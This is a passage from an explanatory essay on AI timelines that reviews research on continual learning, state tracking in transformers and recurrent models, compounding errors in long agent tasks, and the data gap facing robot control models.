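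Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Models did learn within a session. After he rewrote the first few paragraphs of an essay he was co-writing with a model, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. But the next session started from nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tries to solve this by condensing a long session into a summary. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

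Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of task. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He expected enormous effects once it did, because copies of a model could combine what they had learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

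Patel (2025) added an argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay an industry of suppliers for training environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If a model that learned like a person were close, this training would soon be pointless, so Patel inferred that the companies don't expect one soon.

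One answer is that teaching a skill once, during training, takes less effort than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools but thought most jobs depend on skills peculiar to one workplace. His example came from a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel's objection was that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

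The argument about spending is weaker than the one about jobs. A company that expected a humanlike learner in 2028 might still pay to teach a model Excel, because the model could earn money in 2026 and 2027 and the forecast could be wrong. Amodei also gave Patel a different reason for buying the environments, saying that their variety helps a model generalise. The spending is therefore evidence mainly against the view that a humanlike learner will arrive within months.

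Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. He says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, that "all learning is continual" and that only a strange field would need a special term for it. He and Javed, his former student, start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. If so, no amount of training before release can replace learning afterwards. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

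This doesn't by itself imply a long wait. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by repeatedly resetting a few of its least useful units. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in people believing that the current approach is stuck and that a cure exists.

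### How people with short timelines reply

Some doubt that learning on the job is a hard problem for AI. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that it was easier than it seemed, according to Transformer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that companies only need to keep scaling to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

Long context windows are the most obvious way this could happen. Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 10,000 words a day. Over six months, or about 125 working days, that makes 1.25 million words, or roughly 1.7 million tokens. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, so the whole record would just about fit. Patel would answer that much of what an employee learns never becomes text, and that nobody could learn the saxophone from a very long document. This objection is strong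 for physical skills and for work with images and sound, but much weaker for office work that people already do by e-mail and shared documents.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi thinks Patel had simply not built good enough tools. If a few rewritten paragraphs taught the model Patel's style, he could have started each session with a collection of such examples. If the agent kept undoing an improvement, he could have had it explain the reason for the improvement in a code comment, as programmers do for each other. Zvi adds that people underestimate how much it costs to train a human employee, who may not be profitable for years. Few companies have put comparable effort into adapting a model to one job.

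Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Zvi reprints, agreed with Patel that existing models would not automate most office work. But he thought reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn on the job, which is mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and are improving. He also thought most useful tasks had a different obstacle, since models in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer even on a three-hour job, which is too short for months of experience to matter much.

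Greenblatt expects the sheer amount of training to make up for models' inefficient learning. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. Many copies of a model can also gather experience at once. Ten thousand copies that each work 40 hours a week accumulate 400,000 hours, or about 200 working years, every week. In Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, a company uses such data to update its model every week and later every day. Pooling experience works well for knowledge that many workplaces share but does little for the laboratory with unusual slides, where only a few copies ever see the relevant examples. Patel expects even shared knowledge to bring diminishing returns after the first thousand or so copies.

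In his reply to Patel in June 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expected AI to become better than any human programmer first, and research then to go so fast that a method otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. He did not claim to know how companies would achieve it.

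Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. As stated, this objection isn't convincing, because inventors don't need to have the abilities they build. People have written chess programs that play far better than they do. A better version is that research is itself a job in which months of experience matter, so an AI that can't learn from its experiments would be a poor researcher. Patel has since moved towards shorter timelines, but researchers have begun to test this version of his objection.

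### Measuring what experience adds

A high score on a series of related tasks doesn't show that a system learned anything from them, because a more capable model would also do better from the start. *Continual Learning Exam* shows how hard it is to separate learning from initial ability. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments that someone in a particular job might face. In one task, the agent maintains an old processor design for a chip company and has to reuse its earlier list of bug fixes in later assignments. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

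The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Suppose instead that an agent learned nothing but had a chance *p* of passing any level. It would complete, on average,

(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵) / 5

of the levels. With *p* = 0.75, that comes to 46% of the levels and 24% of finished tasks, almost exactly the best result. The score is equally compatible with a lot of learning, since the later levels are harder.

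In the same test, agents that received feedback on a failed submission and one chance to revise it completed more levels than agents with a single attempt, by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But a second attempt helps even if agents carry nothing over to later assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the value of retained knowledge would take a further experiment in which agents start each task from a clean state.

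Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built that comparison into their test. They run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh every time, and define

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

A system that scores 0.6 out of a possible 1 from a fresh start and 0.7 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.1 out of a possible 0.4. A system that scores 0.8 both ways is more capable, but its gain is 0% because it did not improve with experience.

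The tasks come from six fields and contain patterns that a model can't know beforehand. In one of them, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can look things up 15 times per question and gets a higher score for using fewer queries, so it pays to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of that knowledge wrong. These results are for two of the five models that Asawa and colleagues tested:

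| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context window | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses the history | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model writes for itself | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
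| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model writes for itself | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

On average across fields, no system used experience to close more than 25.4% of the gap between its score without experience and the maximum score. This figure doesn't show how far models are from human learning, because it isn't measured against what a person would gain. The gains varied widely between fields. Experience clearly helped with forecasting sales and tracking radio signals, but it made little difference in poker, programming or a task about disease studies. Models often stuck to an early belief after feedback had shown it to be wrong.

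Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notes and for ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4. Both sides can cite these results. The notes did worse than the full history with both models in the table, which fits Patel's warning that written summaries lose too much. But the method that worked best is also the simplest, and it may well improve as context windows grow.

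Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, found much the same on longer sequences. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, so that later tasks could draw on skills from earlier ones. Three models did each sequence both with experience and without. Experience improved the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. For two of the models and three of the fields, the researchers also separated the effect of the context from that of a library of written skills, which the agent could add to after each task:

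| Condition | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Fresh start for every task | 0.469 |
| History and feedback kept in context | 0.585 |
| The same, plus a skill library | 0.582 |

The middle row is a gain of about 22% by Asawa and colleagues' formula, close to their best result. The library added nothing on average, though it usually helped with tasks that required an exact answer and hurt on open-ended ones. Some of the improvement may come from learning what form of answer the grader accepts rather than from professional skill. This could explain part of the jump on healthcare questions with short fixed answers, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% correct to 86% with or without the library.

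### Whether research agents benefit from experience

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI researcher needs to learn on the job. Its agents build small prediction models, for instance to forecast electricity use. They work through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. A persistent agent keeps its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next, while an otherwise identical agent starts afresh each time.

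The researchers measured the quality of the final result and also how soon an agent found good solutions, by averaging its best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. Both gains are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Final score, starting afresh | Gain in speed of search | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
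| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better results. Persistent agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Most of the advantage came from producing a first working solution earlier, as one would expect from an agent that can reuse its old code.

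In another experiment on one series, the agents started afresh but received written lessons from earlier problems. Some got lessons from the same series and others from an unrelated one. Relevant lessons gave three of the four agents a better first attempt, but those three then found good solutions more slowly than the agents with unrelated lessons. Sometimes an agent applied an old lesson too rigidly and tried fewer alternatives.

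The two strongest agents did very well without any experience, so a capable enough model may not need much of it for research problems of this size. This gives some support to short timelines, but half an hour is much too short to show whether experience matters over a project of several months. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs, although three repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar final scores.

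### Methods that change the weights

In all four of these tests the weights stayed fixed. They therefore measure how well models learn from context and notes, and say nothing about methods that would make learning permanent. Google researchers have proposed one such method, which alternates between a waking phase and a "sleep" phase. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber describes how it works:

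1. While awake, the model deals with users as usual and puts new information into a short-term memory. Its permanent weights stay as they are.
2. From time to time it stops taking input. The method then adds small groups of new weights, which are low-rank like those of a LoRA adapter.
3. The enlarged model learns to reproduce what the model could do with its short-term memory. Training rewards it for text that matches in meaning as well as in wording.
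4. The method clears the short-term memory to make room for the next waking phase.
5. In a "dreaming" stage, the model activates unusual combinations of its parts and writes practice examples for itself. It keeps those most likely to improve its abilities and trains on them.

The second step protects against forgetting by putting new information mostly into new weights, so storing it does little damage to old skills. The drawback is that the model grows with every sleep, although low-rank additions are small.

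In Google's experiments, a model learned to translate a series of languages with very few written texts, such as Manchu and Kalamang. It lost almost none of its skill in the earlier languages, whereas models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning lost a lot. On two tests of absorbing new facts, Google's method scored only 48.9% and 46.2%, though the alternatives scored lower. DonanımHaber doesn't give the model's size. The experiments also test only whether a model can retain facts and languages, and retention is only part of how Patel's editors work out what an audience likes.

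Two earlier Google designs show how large the gap in scale can be. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning gives a network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. HOPE, Google's test model for Nested Learning, had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learned like a person would have to collect its own training data and work out for itself which problem it was trying to solve. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the method was enough.

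A company with a working method might still hesitate to release it. Users could deliberately teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might gradually erase its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi points out that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model changes. The company could avoid much of this by updating the model overnight and testing it before redeploying it, so the risks are more likely to slow learning on the job than to prevent it.

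### Douglas's forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, Bricken's colleague at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public evidence doesn't support him so far. Hassabis still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems in April. The best system in *Continual Learning Bench* gained about a quarter of what was possible, and experience only occasionally improved the final results of systems with newer models, such as Opus 5.

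Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, and Anthropic could have a method that it hasn't released. His forecast would look better if he meant only that long contexts and condensed histories would make agents useful in programming, where most of what matters is already text. But nobody has publicly shown a system that meets Patel's standard, which is an AI video editor that after six months understands a channel as well as a person would.

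## Keeping track of a situation over long work

An AI that never learned anything lasting could still do a lot of office work if it could keep track of one job from beginning to end. In his March 2025 conversation with Erdil for Epoch AI, Barnett thought that models' failure to do this was probably the main limit on their economic value. After a few hours of conversation, a model would forget even the broad outline of what it had discussed. Most jobs are ongoing and depend on a lot of history, so he expected fixing this weakness to add enormous value. He thought this might happen within a few years, but he was hesitant because people had been predicting it for a while.

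Erdil agreed that a fix could be worth trillions of dollars a year, but he didn't expect it to cause explosive growth. He also saw weak common sense as a separate problem, citing Colin Fraser's file puzzles.

When people complain that a model loses track, they may mean that it works out the new situation wrongly after something changes, that it works it out correctly but later forgets it, or that it remembers the situation and still acts foolishly. Researchers call working out the new situation *state tracking*, and it has a well-developed mathematical theory. Remembering and acting sensibly lack such a theory, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

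A small example of state tracking is a row of five cups with a ball under the third. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 1, stays there for two swaps, and ends in position 4. If the swap of 1 and 4 had come first, the ball would have ended in position 1, so the order matters. In general, for a starting state *x* and actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the task is to find

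*a*ₙ(… *a*₂(*a*₁(*x*))).

The cup problem is less artificial than it looks. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same problem is part of following a chess game from a list of moves, tracking the variables in a program, and remembering who holds what in a story.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next layer. This makes training fast, because chips can do the work in parallel. But a model with 32 layers has only 32 stages in which one result can build on another, however many changes the text describes.

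Some problems need only a few stages. A model can tell whether a light is on after a thousand flips of a switch by checking whether the number of flips is odd, and it can count them in any order. No such shortcut is known for following the cups. Complexity theorists describe the difference with two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, including every problem that a fixed-depth transformer can solve in one pass. NC¹ also contains problems that need circuits whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Following swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Almost all theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps in one pass, whatever its weights.

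"Arbitrarily long" is an important condition, because a transformer can combine swaps before it knows where the ball is. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 amounts to a single rearrangement of the cups, and so does the next pair of swaps. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, so doubling the number of swaps adds only one more round. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that about

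4 log₂ *n* + 5

layers are enough for *n* steps. By this formula, a model with 32 layers can handle 107 steps and one with 80 layers about 440,000. (The strict version of the proof rounds the logarithm up, which reduces these figures to 64 and about 262,000.)

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of this kind, to find the longest sequence each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length required about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted line, a 24-layer transformer can handle about 310 steps, many more than the 27 that the formula guarantees. Doubling the network's width added only about seven steps.

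### Writing the steps down

A model can avoid the limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap. Every token it writes comes from a new pass through all the layers, and each pass can use the earlier tokens. So a pass only has to apply one swap to the last recorded position.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the benefit of writing out steps depends on how many the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about ten steps for a thousand swaps, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any system with a finite number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time (the class P). *Reasoning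 with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that a model with only one or two layers can follow rearrangements of this kind when it writes out the steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in real models. The models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words, and had to keep a running total. They didn't have to plan or know any facts. Without written reasoning, even very large models struggled to do more than a few steps in one response. With it, GPT-5 could do over 1,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about 430.

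The theory gives little support to long timelines because it applies to models that have to answer immediately, and the leading models of 2026 write thousands of tokens first. They can also write a short program to track the swaps.

It gives little support to short timelines either. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The puzzle also provides a complete list of swaps in a fixed format. But in an office, a client may mention a new deadline halfway through an e-mail about something else. The hard part is noticing that this changes the plan, since a model that has noticed can write the new date in a file.

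### Whether recurrent designs help

Some researchers would prefer a model that doesn't have to write everything down. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state after each, so even a single layer can follow the cups for as long as the swaps continue. Developers mostly gave up on such networks for language because training them one token after another is slow. Newer *linear* recurrent networks can be trained in parallel, and people hoped they would also keep the older networks' ability to track a changing situation.

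The early ones didn't. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that Mamba, the best known, has essentially the same limit as a transformer, and in their experiments it also failed to learn long series of rearrangements. The cause was the restricted way in which it updates its state. A later design called Gated DeltaNet multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current token, and in one version this matrix can be

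I − 2*kk*ᵀ, which for *k* = (1, −1)/√2 has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Multiplying a pair of numbers by this matrix swaps them, which is what the cups require. Without the factor of 2, the matrix would replace both numbers with their average, erasing the difference between them.

Recurrent networks have a fixed-size state, so they can't look up an arbitrary detail from a long text, something transformers do well. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the two, using three Gated DeltaNet layers for every ordinary transformer layer. On small artificial tests, the transformer failed at long state tracking and the recurrent network failed at recalling items from long lists. The hybrid was nearly perfect at both, and at a task that required both together. The recurrent network without the factor of 2 scored about 22% on the longest tracking problems, close to the 20%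 expected from guessing among five answers.

They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights and compared it with a very similar transformer. The scores in this table are from RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Hybrid, same method of extending the context | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
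| Hybrid, different method | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The hybrid is clearly better than the transformer on long texts, although more than half of its 14-point lead at 64,000 tokens comes from the different method of extending the context. It also reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. But the two models were almost level on programming, where better state tracking should help most. After the final stage of training, the hybrid scored 32.4 against the transformer's 30.9 on the main group of coding tests, and 16.8 against 17.7 on a separate one.

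Hybrids look more like a useful improvement in efficiency than a missing piece of intelligence. Merrill and colleagues project that a hybrid with 70 billion weights would need 1.9 times fewer tokens than a transformer, which is worth about half a year of algorithmic progress at the fourfold annual rate that Erdil attributed to Kokotajlo. Nvidia and the developers of Qwen and Kimi have already trained hybrids at large scale.

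### How small errors add up

Even a model that tracks each change almost perfectly can fail at long work. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, if the steps are independent, and if a single mistake ruins the result, then its chance of finishing *N* steps is *pᴺ*:

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
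| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

People with long timelines use this arithmetic to explain why a model that looks excellent in a short demonstration can be useless for a month-long project. The same arithmetic supports short timelines just as well, because raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show on a test of single steps but would let a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argued from this in 2025 that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of work that models can execute is still growing quickly.

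In most work, one mistake doesn't ruin the task, though both arguments assume it does. Programmers routinely make errors and fix them when the tests fail. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that between 39% and 44% of the hand-classified successful runs included an error that the agent then fixed. Under the simple formula, all of those runs would have counted as failures.

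*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) allows for repair with a slightly larger model. At each step, an agent whose work is clean introduces an error with probability *q*. Once the work contains an error, at each step the agent repairs it with probability *r*, or the error causes the whole task to fail with probability *b*. Each error therefore has a chance of *b*/(*b* + *r*) of ending in failure, and the long-run failure rate per step is roughly

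*q* × *b*/(*b* + *r*).

With *q* = 3% and *b* = 5%, an agent that never repairs its errors has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it repairs a quarter of its outstanding errors at each step, the chance rises to about 60%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Repair only slows the compounding, so the same agent has only about a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

The numbers are illustrative, and in practice one error often leads to the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an early GPT-4 programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. It also cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, in which most failures began early with a mistaken belief and produced visible symptoms only much later. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes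 they had made. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason did.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length, and its results don't fit the simple formula either. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, whereas compounding the short-task average would give roughly 34%. Some models did worse than the formula predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded 22% of the time instead of 33%, apparently because it tended to persist with wrong ideas. The best three models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks, so not all language models decline steeply.

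### Ord's half-life and the later data

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding idea to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

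0.5^(*t*/*h*).

This shows why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio, about a quarter, was close enough to the predicted third given how noisy the data were.

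People followed the rule less closely. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which under the rule implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

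In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A more flexible curve had shown that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, for every model in the data. The curve has one extra parameter, *k*:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Ord's original model is the case *k* = 1. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6 and the estimate for people is 0.37, which makes a large difference on tasks far from the 50% horizon:

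| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

METR's later measurements are also evidence against a constant risk of failure. For the models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon, whereas Ord's first model predicts a third. Those ratios correspond to a *k* of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Horizons have grown greatly, but success still declines with task length in much the same way, and people still seem to have an advantage on very long tasks.

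*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why METR's curves can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten hours, with a constant risk of failure within each task. Average success is then 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant risk that fitted the first figure would predict only 4% for the second. The risk appears to fall because almost all the successes on ten-hour tasks come from the easier kind. GPT-5's all-or-nothing record on most of the tasks near its horizon suggests that differences between tasks are large. Researchers can test whether the risk also falls within a task by running an agent many times on the same one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk rises during a run, but the success rates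 it gives for well-known benchmarks are projections from a formula, not measurements.

The choice of curve matters most for timelines if companies will replace workers only when AI is 99% reliable. With a constant risk, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, or two years if horizons double every four months. With *k* = 0.6, it is about ten doublings behind, or nearly three and a half years. Ord adds that the Weibull curve he now slightly favours gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's own curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. At the same doubling rate, that difference adds another year and a half. But 99% may be an unreasonable standard for tasks like METR's, since people fall well short of it too.

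### When nothing signals the mistake

An agent can only repair an error that it notices. *ASIWorld* (2026) tests this in a simulated world where agents have to survive, farm and build over long periods. Most agents eventually recovered when the world rejected an action, often after a lot of trial and error. They did much worse when nothing prompted them. Ten systems completed all three steps of growing food, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal. One building project required 37 pieces in four stages and hundreds of trips to gather and carry material. A running count of the pieces helped agents keep going, but they tended to forget small final steps that had no count.

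It isn't obvious whether to call this poor memory or poor judgement. The instructions may still have been in the context window, in which case the agent had the information but failed to use it at the right time. Engineers can add a checklist to the harness, which would probably fix many such cases. But somebody has to know what belongs on the list, and in an unfamiliar job the agent may have to work that out itself.

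An older test gives clearer evidence that memory is only part of the problem. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, more than the human who tried it. Yet every model had some runs that collapsed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders, and some of those runs never recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. That fits Erdil's view that coherence and good sense are separate abilities, at least for the models of early 2025.

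Newer models run the simulated business much better. The second version of the test covers a simulated year and also starts with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 in early 2026. A higher balance doesn't by itself show that disastrous runs have become rare, and an owner would want to know that before leaving the business alone for a year.

People usually deal with errors that an agent can't see by supervising it. In July 2026, AI ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days of supervised work. Porting means rewriting existing software for a different language or platform, so the old version shows how the new one should behave, which makes many mistakes easy to detect. Supervisors can catch some of the others. Both the old version and the supervisors raise *r* in the model with errors and repairs. The port is therefore good evidence that AI can complete a large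 project with help, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could have kept track of the project alone. The 11 days also can't be compared directly with METR's horizons, which measure human working time. Companies can save money by using AI long before supervision becomes unnecessary, but full automation of remote work would require AI to do the supervisors' jobs too.

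## Robots and physical work

If AI automated all remote work, people would still have to cook, build, nurse, farm and repair things. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon has to argue either that robots will learn these jobs quickly too, or that the transformation can begin without such robots. In July 2026, the best AI model built to control robots completed about 9% of its attempts on a demanding simulated test. In November, a general language model reportedly completed 65%.

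### From camera images to motor commands

The leading design for a general-purpose robot controller is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. According to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the November 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, developers start with a general AI model that takes in images and text and writes text. They then train it further to output movements. A typical VLA runs in a loop:

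1. Cameras photograph the scene. The model divides each image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, much as it does with a word.
2. It turns the instruction, such as "put the red ball in the blue bin", into tokens and adds the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. Its layers process all of this together and output an action, such as a target angle for every joint and a width for each gripper. Two arms with six joints and one gripper each require 14 numbers.
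4. The motors move towards those targets, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Large models are slow to run, so many VLAs output a short series of actions at a time. At 50 actions a second, a series of 50 lasts one second, so by the end the robot is acting on an image that is a second old.

Most of the training data come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. In the simplest version, developers adjust the model's weights to reduce the average of

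‖*a* − π(*o*, *l*)‖²,

where *a* is the action the person chose and π(*o*, *l*) is the action the model computes from what the robot observes, *o*, and the instruction, *l*. Some developers add motion capture, simulations or video filmed from a worker's point of view.

A model trained only to imitate skilled operators is poor at recovering from mistakes, because the operators make few of them. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of a wrong action at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately, it averages 0.1 wrong actions per attempt. But if the first mistake puts the robot in a position unlike any in its training recordings, and every later action is then wrong too, the average is about five. In this worst case, the average number of wrong actions grows with the square of the number of steps.

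Developers increasingly let robots practise through reinforcement learning, as they do when training AI on mathematics problems. But every attempt takes real time, adds wear to the robot and leaves a mess for someone to clear up. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a harness in which AI coding agents do much of this work. The agents reset the task, check the outcome, try new versions on several robots in parallel, and rewrite the training code after failures.

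### The 100,000-year data gap

The case for long timelines has four premises. No dataset of physical actions is as large as the text on the internet. Robots have a poor sense of touch, and simulators don't model physical contact well. Robots must be very reliable to do useful work. Companies also have to build them in large numbers.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a 100,000-year data gap in robotics in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*. The figure is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading nonstop for 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, at 240 words a minute would cover about 12.6 trillion words, which is a realistic size for a training set.

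If a robot model needed the same number of hours of recorded movement, the wait would depend mainly on the number of robots:

| Source of data | Hours recorded per year | Time to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Maniformer, a data company, at its 2026 pace | about 1.3 million | about 650 years |
| 10,000 robots, 6,000 hours a year each | 60 million | about 15 years |
| 100,000 robots, 6,000 hours a year each | 600 million | about 18 months |

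Maniformer told ChinaTalk that it had collected more than a million hours of data since its founding in February. That is one of the largest collections anyone has described publicly, but it is little more than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. Ten thousand robots would record as much as Maniformer has in six days.

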